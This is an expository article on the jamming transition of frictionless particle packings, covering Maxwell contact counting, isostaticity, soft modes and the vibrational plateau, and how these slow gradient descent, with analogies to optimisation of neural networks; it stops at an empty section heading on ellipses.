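# The jamming transition and its soft modes as a model of slow optimisation

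## Jamming, energy landscapes and gradient descent

Jamming is the transition in which a disordered collection of particles stops flowing and becomes rigid, typically because the particles are packed more densely. Sand, foam and emulsions all jam. Physicists have studied the transition closely since the late 1990s, partly because a packing near it can deform in many ways that take almost no energy. These deformations are called soft modes, and a packing that is settling towards rest loses energy very slowly along them. The same equation describes this settling and gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks and for fitting most models with continuous parameters. Jamming is therefore a candidate model of why optimisation so often becomes very slow.

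### Sand, foam and the 1998 phase diagram

Grain pours through a hopper but jams when the flow slackens. Shaving foam holds its shape until something pushes it hard enough, and then it flows. *The Jamming Transition and the Marginally Stable Solid* (Arceri, Corwin and O'Hern, 2022) gives ice cream and mayonnaise as further examples, and traces the first academic study of jamming to 1727, when the clergyman Stephen Hales compressed dried peas in an iron pot and looked at the contacts between them.

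In all these materials the particles are too big for heat to move them. A grain of sand weighs roughly 10¹⁸ times as much as one of its own atoms, so once it reaches a stable position it stays there until something pushes it. The atoms in window glass jostle constantly while it forms, but glass is also a rigid solid with the disordered structure of a liquid. *Jamming is not just cool any more* (Liu and Nagel, 1998) proposed one phase diagram for both kinds of solid, with three axes: temperature, inverse density and applied load. Rigid states lie near the origin, and a material can reach that region when a liquid is cooled, a suspension is compressed or stress is taken off a foam. *Twenty-five years of the jamming phase diagram* (Liu and Nagel, 2023) describes the diagram as an organising principle for observations on very different scales. That is a fair description, because most of the diagram's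 boundary is not sharp and marks where a material's response becomes slower than an experimenter is prepared to wait.

One point on the boundary, at zero temperature and zero shear stress, is sharp. Physicists call it Point J, and almost everything that follows concerns the region around it.

### The soft-sphere model

The standard model of Point J leaves out friction, gravity and heat. It consists of spheres (disks, in two dimensions) that push each other apart when they overlap and otherwise ignore each other. For two particles whose centres lie a distance r apart and whose radii add up to σ, the overlap is 1 − r/σ if that number is positive, and zero if the particles do not touch. The energy of the whole packing is

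E = ½ Σ (overlap)²,

with the sum running over all pairs. Each overlapping pair behaves like a compressed spring, and the overlap stands in for the squashing of a real droplet or grain. The control parameter is the packing fraction φ, the share of the available volume that the particles fill.

O'Hern, Silbert and colleagues (2003), in *Jamming at Zero Temperature and Zero Applied Stress*, studied what happens as φ rises. They placed particles at random in a periodic box and moved them downhill in energy until the energy could fall no further. At low φ the particles push one another apart until none overlap, and the energy ends at zero. Above a threshold φ_J there is no longer room for that, and the energy stays above zero however long the minimisation runs. They then compressed and sheared the final packings slightly, and found that resistance to compression and resistance to shear appeared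 at the same packing fraction, to within 2 parts in 100,000 for equal spheres. The packing therefore becomes solid at the point where overlaps become unavoidable.

In a small system the threshold varies from one random start to the next. The spread shrinks roughly as 0.16*N*^−0.55, where *N* is the number of particles, so it is about 0.004 for a thousand particles and zero in the limit of infinite size. The threshold stayed the same when O'Hern and colleagues made the springs stiffer or softer than harmonic. For equal spheres in three dimensions they put it at 0.639, compared with 0.74 for the densest crystal. Bautista and Corwin (2026), in *Slow Dynamics and the Geometry of Jammed Packings*, use 0.647 for equal spheres and 0.842 for disks of mixed sizes. The sizes are mixed to keep the disks from crystallising.

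### Why φ_J depends on the preparation

The jamming thresholds of 0.64 and 0.84 apply to packings that start from random positions. O'Hern and colleagues had already noted that a slower quench, which gives the particles time to move about, raises the threshold. Chaudhuri, Berthier and Sastry (2009), in *Jamming transitions in amorphous packings of frictionless spheres*, showed that the effect persists in large systems. They equilibrated a fluid mixture of two sizes of sphere at one of four densities, compressed it too fast for it to rearrange, and located the threshold. The least dense fluid gave 0.648 and the densest 0.662. With 8,000 particles, the scatter among packings from the same starting density was about 0.0005 or less, so the gap between those two thresholds is more than twenty times the scatter.

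Ozawa, Berthier and Coslovich (2017), in *Exploring the jamming transition over a wide range of critical densities*, extended the range of φ_J to between 0.655 and 0.70, using an algorithm that swaps particle sizes and so equilibrates much denser fluids. Their data also show why φ_J had long looked unique. Starting fluids with packing fractions below about 0.53 all jammed at 0.655, as did random starting configurations, and φ_J rose only for denser starting fluids.

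A denser starting fluid affects the final packing because its particles are already too crowded to lose their earlier arrangement. The same slowing occurs at the glass transition, where thermally agitated particles become so crowded or so cold that they can no longer rearrange in any practical time. The glass transition is easy to confuse with jamming, which strictly speaking exists only at zero temperature. Ikeda, Berthier and Sollich (2012), in *Unified study of glass and jamming rheology in soft particle systems*, found both in one simulated mixture. Its viscosity rose steeply as the packing fraction approached about 0.59 where thermal motion mattered, and about 0.64 where it did not.

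The behaviour close to the threshold does not change with preparation. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that pressure and contact number followed the same power laws above all four of their thresholds. Galliano and Berthier (2026), in *Glass and jamming transitions in a random organization model*, reached the same conclusion by pushing overlapping disks apart with small random kicks instead of minimising an energy. Their φ_J again rose continuously with the pressure of the starting fluid, but the exponent for the number of near-contacts matched the value from energy-minimised packings over eight decades in gap size. For a model, a packing's distance from its own threshold therefore matters much more than the number 0.64.

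### Landscapes and modes

The coordinates of all the particles form a list of N numbers, called the degrees of freedom. A thousand spheres in three dimensions have N = 3,000. Each arrangement of the particles is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the energy landscape is the surface whose height at each point is E. In optimisation, "landscape" also refers to the loss as a function of the adjustable parameters. Below φ_J, gradient descent ends in a flat region where E = 0. Above φ_J, the landscape has an enormous number of separate minima with positive energy.

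The gradient is the list of the N first derivatives of E, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Where it vanishes the forces balance. Such a point is a minimum if no small displacement lowers the energy, and a saddle point if some displacements lower it and others raise it. To tell the two apart one needs the Hessian, the N × N matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are N mutually perpendicular directions, the modes, and its eigenvalues λ are the curvatures along them. If a₁, a₂, … are the displacements along the modes, then near a point where the forces balance

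E ≈ E₀ + ½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …).

Each mode therefore acts as an independent spring of stiffness λ. A unit mass on that spring would oscillate at frequency ω = √λ, so physicists speak of vibrational modes and frequencies even when, as here, nothing vibrates. A soft mode has a small positive λ, and a zero mode has λ = 0. Moving along a mode with negative λ lowers the energy, and the number of negative eigenvalues at a saddle is its index.

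The energy of two touching spheres has curvature 1/σ² along the line of their centres. In the sideways direction, the curvature is zero when the spheres barely touch and slightly negative when they overlap, because sliding reduces the overlap. A soft mode of a whole packing is a joint motion in which nearly every touching pair slides sideways and hardly any pair presses together. Contact counting explains why such motions exist near φ_J and why their number grows there.

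The energy landscape also has exactly flat directions. About 5% of the particles in a jammed packing are "rattlers", which sit loose in a cage of neighbours without touching any of them, so moving one slightly does not change the energy. Sliding the whole packing as one block does not change it either. O'Hern and colleagues found no other zero modes in jammed packings as little as 10⁻⁶ above the threshold.

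The spring picture gives a set of modes that is valid only while the set of contacts stays fixed. Particles repel each other only when they touch, so the curvature of the energy jumps whenever a pair touches or separates.

### Gradient descent, one mode at a time

Gradient descent moves the configuration x along the negative gradient:

dx/dt = −∇E.

Ikeda, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Universal relaxation dynamics of sphere packings below jamming*, use this equation for particles in a thick fluid, where drag is so strong that inertia drops out and velocity is proportional to force. Droplets settling in an emulsion and an optimiser lowering a loss thus obey the same law. Near a minimum the law separates into one equation per mode, da/dt = −λa, whose solution is

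a(t) = a(0) exp(−λt).

The displacement falls by a factor of e in a time 1/λ. The energy in the mode is proportional to the square of the displacement, so it decays twice as fast, as exp(−2λt). When only the softest mode still has energy, the relaxation time τ of the packing is 1/(2λ), where λ is the value for that mode.

A computer runs gradient descent in discrete steps. Each step of size η subtracts η∇E from x, which multiplies the displacement along a mode of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Suppose two modes have curvatures 1 and 0.01, each starts with a displacement of 1, and η = 1. The first displacement vanishes in one step. The second is multiplied by 0.99 at every step, so it takes about 460 steps to shrink a hundredfold.

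The energy is at first a poor guide to the distance from the minimum. It falls 99% in the first step, from 0.505 to 0.0049, while the configuration is still 0.99 away. After this steep drop, the energy decays slowly.

A longer step does not help much. The best fixed step, just under η = 2, cuts the 460 steps to about 230. Above η = 2, each step along the stiff direction lands farther from the minimum than it started, and the iteration diverges. Because the stiffest mode limits the step size and the softest mode converges slowest, the number of steps depends on the ratio of their curvatures. Step size is also limited in simulated packings. In *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, Bautista and Corwin (2025) found that steps above 0.01 in their units often overshot the minimum or diverged. Even well below that, the step size could affect which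 minimum the packing ended in.

If the second curvature is 0.0001, the hundredfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. If it is exactly zero, the descent is over after the first step. No force acts along that direction, so the displacement never changes, but it also holds no energy to remove. The delay therefore grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero, and disappears only when the curvature is exactly zero.

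How much the delay matters depends on the accuracy one wants, since a softer mode holds less energy for the same displacement. If many modes start with equal displacements, those with λ near 1/(2t) hold the most energy at time t, because stiffer modes have already relaxed and softer ones never held much. The descent therefore relaxes stiffer modes before softer ones, and its speed at late times depends on how many soft modes there are.

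### From packings to optimisation

Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems*, treat each requirement that two particles not overlap as a constraint, and E as a measure of the total violation. An unjammed packing is then a solved constraint satisfaction problem, and a jammed one is a problem that descent has failed to solve. Training a classifier fits the same scheme. Whether the training loss can reach zero depends on the ratio of data to adjustable parameters, and for large problems the answer changes sharply at a critical ratio, much as the energy of a packing does at φ_J. Folena and colleagues also note that search algorithms slow down around such transitions. In packings just below jamming, Ikeda, Kawasaki and colleagues measured a relaxation time that diverges as φ approaches φ_J and matched it to a single soft mode. They expect the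 same timescale to govern the algorithms that physicists use to study jamming.

None of this yet shows that slow descent always has the same cause. Gradient descent can also slow down near saddle points or because of noise, even when the minimum has no soft modes. The stronger claim examined here is that soft modes like those at jamming, with small but non-zero curvature, determine the speed of continuous optimisation.

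## Counting contacts at the jamming point

Soft modes appear near φ_J because a packing there has barely enough contacts to be rigid. Frictionless spheres in d dimensions jam with an average of z = 2d contacts per particle, or four for disks and six for spheres. Two counting arguments give this number, one showing that a packing at φ_J cannot have more contacts and the other that it cannot have fewer. The argument against fewer contacts depends on the particles being round, and it fails for ellipses.

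### Maxwell's count

In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell asked when an engineering structure is rigid. Matthieu Wyart's thesis, *On the Rigidity of Amorphous Solids*, illustrates Maxwell's answer with four points joined by springs in a plane. The points have eight coordinates, but three combinations of these only shift or turn the whole figure, so five remain. Each spring fixes one distance and removes one of the five. Four springs in a square therefore leave one free motion, which folds the square into a rhombus, and a fifth spring across the diagonal prevents it.

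Let N be the number of relevant degrees of freedom and N_c the number of contacts. At least N − N_c independent motions, called zero modes, leave the length of every contact unchanged to first order, so a rigid structure generally needs N_c ≥ N. A structure with N_c = N is isostatic, and one with fewer contacts is hypostatic. An isostatic structure is only just rigid, because removing any contact creates a zero mode.

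Each contact joins two particles, so n particles with z contacts each have nz/2 contacts in total. In d dimensions they have dn coordinates, and setting the two numbers equal gives z = 2d. This condition applies to the packing as a whole. Four contacts can trap a single sphere among fixed neighbours, but 1,000 spheres with z = 4 would have only 2,000 contacts for their 3,000 coordinates, so about 1,000 collective motions would meet no resistance.

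### Why there cannot be more than N contacts

As a packing above φ_J slowly expands, its energy falls to zero at φ_J. The energy is a sum of squared overlaps, so every overlap must also reach zero there, leaving the centres of each touching pair exactly σ apart. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, treat these conditions as N_c equations in N unknowns. Each equation normally lowers the dimension of the set of solutions by one. In three-dimensional space, one equation normally leaves a surface, two leave a curve, three leave a point, and four leave nothing. Solutions therefore exist only if N_c ≤ N.

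The counting argument assumes that the equations are independent, but in a perfect crystal they are not. Each sphere in the densest crystal touches twelve others, twice the number that the argument allows, because symmetry makes half of the equations redundant. Tiny differences in particle size destroy this redundancy. Zhang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Jamming Criticality and Self-Organizing Principles*, started from perfect crystals and gradually widened the distribution of particle sizes. However small the spread, the contact number approached 2d once the pressure was low enough, even though the particles still sat almost on a lattice. In two dimensions, the distribution of contact numbers also settled into a fixed pattern, with about 31% of the particles having three contacts, 42% four, 24% five and 4% six.

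### Why there cannot be fewer

Maxwell's springs were at their natural length, whereas the contacts in a packing above φ_J are already pushing. This adds a term to the energy. When two touching particles move, let u∥ be their relative displacement along the line of centres and u⊥ their relative displacement sideways. Wyart, Silbert and colleagues, in *Effects of compression on the vibrational modes of marginally jammed solids*, expand the energy in these displacements. For the harmonic spheres used here, the result is

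change in E ≈ ½ Σ [ u∥²/σ² − (overlap/σr) u⊥² ],

with the sum running over all touching pairs. The linear terms cancel because the forces balance. The Hessian thus splits into two matrices. The stiffness part comes from u∥² and is never negative. The pre-stress part comes from u⊥² and is proportional to the force that each contact already carries.

For spheres the pre-stress part is negative, because moving one sphere sideways by u increases the distance between the two centres from r to √(r² + u²), which reduces the overlap.

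Suppose a packing above φ_J has N_c < N contacts. Then at least N − N_c independent motions satisfy u∥ = 0 at every contact, so touching pairs only slide past each other. For these motions the stiffness part is zero and the pre-stress part is negative, so moving along any of them lowers the packing's energy. The packing is therefore at a saddle point, and gradient descent has not finished. This means a stable packing of spheres needs N_c ≥ N. Since N_c ≤ N at φ_J, spheres jam with N_c = N.

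Martin van Hecke's review *Jamming of Soft Particles* (2009) explains that the same lower bound follows from the forces. Each contact contributes one unknown force, and each particle contributes d equations of force balance. If there are more equations than unknowns, normally all the forces must be zero, and nothing holds the packing together.

### A packing of 1,000 spheres

A thousand spheres in a periodic three-dimensional box have 3,000 coordinates. Moving the whole packing along any of the three axes changes no overlap, which leaves N = 2,997 degrees of freedom. An isostatic packing therefore has 2,997 contacts, or an average of z = 5.994 per sphere. The difference from 6 approaches zero as the number of spheres grows.

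If z is only 5.7, the packing has 2,850 contacts and is 147 short. The stiffness part of its Hessian therefore has 147 zero modes. If the particles touch without overlapping, these directions are strictly flat and do not slow gradient descent. If the particles do overlap, the pre-stress part gives these directions a slightly negative curvature, and the packing slides down them. Neither case gives them the small positive curvature of a soft mode, so any soft mode that delays the descent has to come from the other 2,850 directions.

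A packing that resists compression needs one contact more than the isostatic number. With 2,997 contacts, the isostatic number for 1,000 spheres in a periodic box, the spheres can generally satisfy all the equations and touch without overlapping, so the energy and pressure are zero. The extra contact prevents this. Goodrich, Liu and Nagel (2012), in *Finite-Size Scaling at the Jamming Transition*, tested this in packings of 64 to 4,096 particles at pressures spanning seven orders of magnitude. As the pressure approached zero, the average excess over the isostatic number approached one contact for the whole packing, in both two and three dimensions. They never found a properly minimised packing that resisted compression with fewer contacts than this.

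The count so far excludes rattlers, and including them gives a misleading result. If 50 of the 1,000 spheres are rattlers, about the usual share, the other 950 have 2,847 relevant degrees of freedom and need 2,848 contacts. Dividing by 950 particles gives z = 5.996, but dividing by all 1,000 gives 5.70, which wrongly makes the packing seem about 150 contacts short.

Rattlers also complicate the contact count in simulations because they can rest against a neighbour with an overlap no larger than the rounding error. Van Hecke recommends discarding these contacts and leaving rattlers out of z, but including their volume in φ. Large holes in the contact network are rare, and in simulations by O'Hern and colleagues most holes held a single rattler. Wyart's thesis gives a geometrical reason for this. The particles around a hole can only push, so they have to form a vault, and a large vault is nearly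 flat and cannot balance the forces on it.

### The square-root law above jamming

O'Hern and colleagues measured z in packings of 1,024 disks and 512 spheres. Each packing has its own φ_J, so they first located it by compressing or expanding the packing in tiny steps until the pressure appeared or vanished. As a packing crosses φ_J from below, z jumps from 0 to an estimated 3.98 for disks and 5.98 for spheres, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The values were the same for equal and mixed sphere sizes, and for harmonic and softer springs.

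Above φ_J the excess Δz, here per particle, follows

Δz = z₀ √(φ − φ_J).

The fitted exponent was 0.50 ± 0.03 in every case, and z₀ is about 3.5 for disks and 7.9 for spheres. A packing of 1,000 spheres therefore has roughly 400 extra contacts when φ is 0.01 above φ_J, 40 when it is 0.0001 above, and 4 when it is 0.000001 above, and the excess goes to zero at φ_J.

Jammed packings have a great many near-contacts. Early simulations suggested that the number of gaps smaller than h grows as √h, and closing these gaps evenly gives the observed square-root growth of Δz with compression. If gaps of all small sizes were equally common, the same even compression would make Δz grow linearly, because compressing twice as far would close twice as many gaps.

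This explanation is probably incomplete. Van Hecke points out that particles near φ_J mostly slide past one another instead of moving together evenly. The gap distribution also does not quite fit. The simple argument needs an exponent of 0.5, but Geiger and colleagues cite a more accurate value of 0.41. With even compression, that value would make Δz grow with an exponent of 0.59, which is outside the error of the measurements.

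Stability gives a second explanation for how the excess Δz grows. The bound N_c ≥ N is necessary for stability above φ_J but not sufficient, because the pre-stress part grows with compression and also lowers the curvature in directions where the stiffness part is small but not zero. Wyart and colleagues estimate that a packing at pressure p is stable only if Δz is at least of order √p. For harmonic springs p is proportional to φ − φ_J, so this minimum grows as √(φ − φ_J), the same scaling as the observed excess.

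Very close to φ_J, the number of extra contacts stops following the square-root law and levels off at one. In *Jamming in finite systems* (2014), Goodrich and colleagues put this change at about ten extra contacts in the whole packing, whatever its size. By the formula above, a packing of 1,000 spheres has ten extra contacts at φ − φ_J ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶, so testing the law closer to jamming requires a larger packing.

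### Friction

Real grains have friction, so a contact can transmit a sideways force as well as a push. Each contact then contributes d unknown force components instead of one, and torques must balance as well as forces. Repeating the count gives z ≥ d + 1, while the condition that particles touch without overlapping still gives z ≤ 2d. Frictional spheres can therefore jam with between four and six contacts, and disks with between three and four.

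Where a packing falls in this range depends on the friction coefficient and on how it was prepared. In simulations z is close to 2d when friction is weak and falls towards d + 1 when it is very strong. One packing of disks with a friction coefficient of 10 had z ≈ 3.06 at a packing fraction of only 0.77, so even this packing had slightly more contacts than its isostatic number of 3. Van Hecke's review explains that power laws in the distance to jamming are the exception for such packings. Friction also makes jamming harder to use as a model of optimisation. Frictional forces depend on the history of a contact as well as on the particles' positions, so there is no fixed energy landscape for gradient descent to go down.

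### Why ellipses jam with fewer contacts

An ellipse in the plane has three coordinates, two for its centre and one for its angle, so Maxwell's count predicts z = 6. For disks it predicts 4, since rotating a disk about its centre doesn't change the packing. If the count held for ellipses, z would jump from 4 to 6 as soon as the disks became slightly oval.

Donev, Connelly and colleagues, in *Hypoconstrained Jammed Packings of Nonspherical Hard Particles*, simulated packings of 1,000 ellipses and of 10,000 ellipsoids, and found that z rises steeply but continuously from its value for round particles, instead of jumping. Schreck and colleagues, in *A comparison of jamming behavior* (2010), packed 480 ellipses of various lengths and found that z comes within a few per cent of 6 as the ellipses get longer, but stays below it. For nearly round particles, the excess of z over 2d grows as the square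 root of α − 1, where α is the aspect ratio. Brito, Ikeda and colleagues, in *Universality of jamming of non-spherical particles* (2018), found the same square root for several other shapes, and even for spheres whose radii can adjust.

The upper bound holds for particles of any shape, because overlaps always vanish at φ_J. However, the pre-stress part is not always negative. Donev and colleagues show why with a thought experiment, which starts with a jammed packing of disks and draws around each disk a polygon whose sides touch it at its contacts. The contacts and forces stay the same, with z = 4, but the particles can no longer turn, because turning would drive the side of one polygon into the side of its neighbour. Curved sides also prevent turning if they are flat enough.

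A single contact shows what happens to the energy. Let its overlap be h, and suppose that turning the particle by a small angle θ adds cθ² to the overlap, with c > 0. The energy becomes

½(h + cθ²)² = ½h² + hcθ² + ½c²θ⁴.

The overlap has no term linear in θ, so the stiffness part of the Hessian is zero. But the pre-stress part is now positive, with a curvature of 2hc, so the existing force holds the particle in place. Gels are rigid because of the same effect with the sign of the force reversed. They have fewer links than Maxwell's count requires, but their polymer strands are under tension and so resist being pushed sideways.

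At φ_J, h = 0 and only the θ⁴ term remains, so the direction has zero curvature but is not flat. Gradient descent on this term alone reduces θ as 1/√t, which is much slower than any exponential. Physicists call such directions quartic modes. A thousand nearly circular ellipses have 2,998 relevant degrees of freedom but only about 2,000 contacts at jamming, so they have roughly 1,000 quartic modes. Above φ_J, the pressure turns these into soft modes with curvatures proportional to the overlap.

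Packings with so few contacts might not be rigid, since some of the 1,000 directions might let the particles escape. Donev and colleagues therefore designed a rigidity test that includes the curvature of the surfaces at each contact, and their ellipse and ellipsoid packings passed it, even when the particles were very close to round. Not all particles that can rotate form hypostatic packings. In *Hypostatic jammed packings of frictionless nonspherical particles* (2017), ellipses and spherocylinders (cylinders with rounded ends) jam with fewer than the full number of contacts, while some other nonspherical shapes always jam with the full number.

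Part of the lower bound still holds. Shifting a convex particle sideways still reduces its overlaps, so contacts must block these motions as they do for spheres, and z cannot fall below 2d. Geiger and colleagues generalise this. If the pre-stress part has N₋ negative eigenvalues, the stiffness part must be positive throughout the space they span, which takes at least N₋ contacts. For spheres N₋ = N and the packing is isostatic. For ellipses N₋ is smaller, and Geiger and colleagues argue that the same is true of neural networks, with badly fitted training examples in place of contacts.

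## Soft modes near jamming

The late stages of gradient descent in a jammed packing depend on how many soft modes the packing has. The density of modes D(ω) is defined so that D(ω)dω is the share of modes with frequencies between ω and ω + dω. As before, ω = √λ, and the spheres have diameter 1 and mass 1. Near φ_J, a packing has far more low-frequency modes than an ordinary solid.

### Sound waves and the plateau

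The softest modes of an ordinary solid are sound waves. The longest wave that fits into a block of side L has a frequency of order 1/L, and shorter waves have higher frequencies. Because waves can travel in d independent directions, the number with frequencies below ω grows as ω^d. The density of modes D(ω) therefore grows as ω^(d−1), which is the Debye law. In three dimensions, lowering ω by a factor of 10 reduces the number of modes below it by a factor of 1,000.

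Silbert, Liu and Nagel (2005), in *Vibrations and diverging length scales near the unjamming transition*, computed the modes of simulated packings of 1,024 to 10,000 equal spheres, with φ − φ_J between 10⁻⁸ and 0.1. Close to φ_J, D(ω) no longer followed the Debye law and stayed flat down to the lowest frequencies. In more compressed packings this plateau ended at a frequency ω*, below which D(ω) fell towards zero. Over more than four decades, ω* grew as (φ − φ_J)^(0.48 ± 0.03). The excess contact number Δz grows with almost the same exponent, so ω* is proportional to Δz.

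The modes also change shape near φ_J. In a packing of 1,024 disks, the softest mode looked like a wave at 0.1 above φ_J but had nothing wave-like about it at 10⁻⁸ above.

### The cutting argument

Wyart, Nagel and Witten (2005) gave an explanation of the plateau in *Geometric origin of excess low-frequency vibrational modes in weakly-connected amorphous solids*. They start from a packing exactly at φ_J, in a periodic box of side L that holds about L³ spheres. The packing is isostatic, so cutting any contact creates one zero mode.

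1. Cut every contact that crosses a plane through the box. There are about L² of them, so about L² zero modes appear. An ordinary solid has many more contacts than it needs, and the same cut frees almost nothing.

2. Turn the zero modes into trial modes of the original packing. A zero mode leaves the remaining contacts at their old lengths, but it would stretch or squeeze the contacts on the plane if they were put back. To prevent this, multiply the displacement of each particle by sin(πx/L), where x is its distance from the plane. The displacement now vanishes at the plane, so the cut contacts can return. Elsewhere the factor differs slightly between neighbours, by at most about π/L, so each contact changes length by a fraction 1/L of the displacement. The energy depends on the square of that change, which gives the trial mode a curvature of order 1/L² and a frequency of order 1/L.

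3. Relate the trial modes to the true modes, which are the eigenvectors of the Hessian. If a symmetric matrix has m perpendicular trial directions with curvatures no greater than λ, at least m/2 of its eigenvalues lie below 2λ. The packing therefore has about L² true modes with frequencies below about 1/L.

4. Divide. About L² of the roughly L³ modes lie in a frequency range of width 1/L, so their density is L²/(L³ × 1/L) = 1, whatever the size of the box. An ordinary solid has only about three modes in this range, which gives a density of order 1/L² and agrees with the Debye law.

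The same reasoning applies to smaller cubes cut out of the box, down to a few particles across, which extends the result from frequencies near 1/L to much higher ones. The argument gives a lower bound on the number of soft modes, but the simulated plateau shows that the true number scales the same way.

Above φ_J the packing has surplus contacts. A cube of side l contains about l³Δz/2 of them, while cutting it free removes about l² contacts at its surface. A large cube stays rigid after the cut, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Zero modes appear only if l is smaller than a length l* of order 1/Δz. The trial modes built from such cubes have frequencies above about 1/l*, so the plateau begins at

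ω* ~ 1/l* ~ Δz.

The simulations agree with this up to Δz ≈ 2. For spheres, the square-root law gives Δz ≈ 0.8 when φ is 0.01 above φ_J and Δz ≈ 0.08 when φ is 0.0001 above it. From the first packing to the second, l* grows tenfold and ω* falls tenfold.

The argument also explains why the exponent changes when the springs are not harmonic. If the energy of a contact grows as the overlap to the power 5/2, its stiffness vanishes at φ_J, and the cutting argument predicts an exponent of 3/4 for ω*. Silbert and colleagues measured 0.78 ± 0.03.

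The length l* appears only in how the packing responds, not in how its particles are arranged. Other lengths also diverge at φ_J. Near φ_J a packing resists shear weakly, so transverse sound travels at a speed proportional to √Δz. Its wavelength at ω* is this speed divided by ω*, which grows only as 1/√Δz, or (φ − φ_J)^(−1/4). Silbert and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.24. *The jamming scenario* (2010) lists another length, with an exponent of about 0.7, derived from how φ_J shifts with system size, but does not explain it.

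The weak step in the cutting argument is multiplying the zero modes by sin(πx/L). This works only if many of the modes extend across the box, since a mode confined near the cut plane nearly vanishes. Wyart, Nagel and Witten point out that other cuts would fail. Cutting every contact inside a ball, for example, mostly frees single spheres. They checked numerically that a plane cut yields enough extended modes. However, *On Variational Arguments for Vibrational Modes near Jamming* (2016) reports that later simulations contradict one of the argument's hypotheses. Its replacement argument adds springs instead of cutting them and assumes nothing about the shape of the zero modes. It gives the same scaling for the soft modes, so the plateau does not depend on the contradicted hypothesis. Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Stability of jammed packings I*, likewise keep l* but redefine it as a rigidity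 length, roughly the smallest size at which a piece with free edges can still be rigid.

### From frequencies to curvatures

Gradient descent depends on the curvature λ and not on the frequency. Let ρ(λ) be the density of curvatures. The number of modes in an interval is the same in either variable, so ρ(λ)dλ = D(ω)dω, and since ω = √λ,

ρ(λ) = D(√λ) / (2√λ).

On the plateau, D is constant, so ρ(λ) is proportional to λ^(−1/2) and grows as the curvature λ decreases. Under the Debye law in three dimensions, ρ(λ) is instead proportional to λ^(1/2) and shrinks as λ decreases.

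After a time t, gradient descent has barely moved along modes with curvature below about 1/(2t). On the plateau, the share of modes with curvature below λ is proportional to √λ. Running gradient descent a hundred times longer therefore leaves a tenth as many modes unrelaxed, compared with a thousandth in a Debye solid. No mode on the plateau is flat, so all of them eventually relax.

The plateau ends at the curvature λ* = ω*², which is proportional to Δz². Halving Δz therefore quarters λ* and quadruples the relaxation time 1/(2λ*) of a mode at the edge. Since Δz grows as √(φ − φ_J), halving φ − φ_J only doubles this time.

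A plateau also exists below φ_J. Ikeda, Kawasaki and colleagues found one in packings of 3,000 spheres that had relaxed to zero energy, and its onset was proportional to the number of missing contacts. The packings also had zero modes, as contact counting requires, and a single isolated mode at a much lower frequency than the plateau.

### A random matrix with the same edge

The plateau follows from the number of contacts and hardly from where they are. A random matrix can therefore reproduce it. The stiffness part of the Hessian is a sum of one term per contact, and each term adds curvature along a single direction in the N-dimensional space. Suppose these directions are random, and let c = N_c/N be the number of contacts per degree of freedom. For large N, and with a suitable choice of units, the eigenvalues then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. If c > 1 they fill the range between

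λ₋ = (√c − 1)² and λ₊ = (√c + 1)²,

with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ − λ₋)(λ₊ − λ)) / (2πλ).

At c = 1 the lower edge is zero, and for small λ the density becomes 1/(π√λ), which is the λ^(−1/2) law of the plateau. When c is slightly above 1, the lower edge is close to (c − 1)²/4. For spheres in three dimensions c − 1 = Δz/6, so the edge scales as Δz², as in the cutting argument. The edge is at 0.0024 for a packing with 10% more contacts than degrees of freedom, and at 0.0006 for one with 5% more.

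Ikeda (2022), in *Universality of classical and quantum SAT-UNSAT transitions of convex continuous satisfaction problems*, obtains this law from a problem without particles. The task is to satisfy M random linear equations in N unknowns with a solution of fixed length, and M/N corresponds to c. If M < N, a solution exists and a fraction 1 − M/N of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. If M > N, no solution exists and the minimum loss per unknown is λ₋/2.

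In Ikeda's problem the matrix is random by construction. Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Spectrum of Normal Modes in Low-Temperature Glasses*, derived the same law for the perceptron, a simple classifier whose constraints are inequalities. Which constraints are violated depends on where the descent ends, and this could in principle make the matrix less random. Franz and colleagues showed that this dependence is negligible for large N, because each constraint involves all the variables. In simulations with 1,600 variables, the law fitted the Hessian even at the local minima where the descent got stuck.

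In a packing, each contact involves only two neighbouring particles. A random matrix lacks this local structure, so it gives the right number of soft modes but not their shape. It has no sound waves and no length l*, and each of its modes spreads over all the variables.

### How compression moves the edge

Both the cutting argument and the law above leave out the pre-stress part of the Hessian. This has little effect for sound waves, because touching particles in a wave move about as much along the line joining their centres as across it. The pre-stress part therefore changes the curvature by only a small fraction, proportional to the pressure p.

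In a plateau mode the contacts hardly change length, but they slide sideways by about as much as the particles move. The pre-stress part then subtracts an amount of order p from the curvature, however small the curvature already was. In *Effects of compression on the vibrational modes of marginally jammed solids*, Wyart and colleagues conclude that the lowest plateau modes have a curvature of at most

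A₁Δz² − A₂p,

where A₁ and A₂ are positive constants. Compression thus acts on the edge in two opposite ways. It creates contacts, which raise the edge, and it increases the contact forces, which lower it. In the random-matrix version the forces subtract a constant ζ from every eigenvalue, so the lower edge becomes (√c − 1)² − ζ, and near φ_J ζ is proportional to the pressure.

Wyart and colleagues separated the effects of contacts and forces by comparing packings of 1,024 spheres with copies that had the same contacts but no forces. The plateau ended abruptly at ω* in the copies, but soft modes continued to much lower frequencies in the real packings. The contributions from contacts and forces nearly cancel in the real packings because Δz² grows in proportion to p. Zhang and colleagues found the same proportionality in their nearly perfect crystals at low pressure.

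If the cancellation is exact, the curvatures extend down to zero. Franz and colleagues find that D(ω) is then flat above a frequency √ζ and falls as ω² below it. In three dimensions the Debye law has the same exponent, but the packing has many more modes than that law predicts, by a factor that grows as 1/ζ on approaching φ_J. Soft modes are therefore plentiful down to the curvature λ* and become scarcer below it. Because the packing has curvatures lower than λ*, λ* alone cannot give the time at which the descent ends.

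### The spectrum of ellipses

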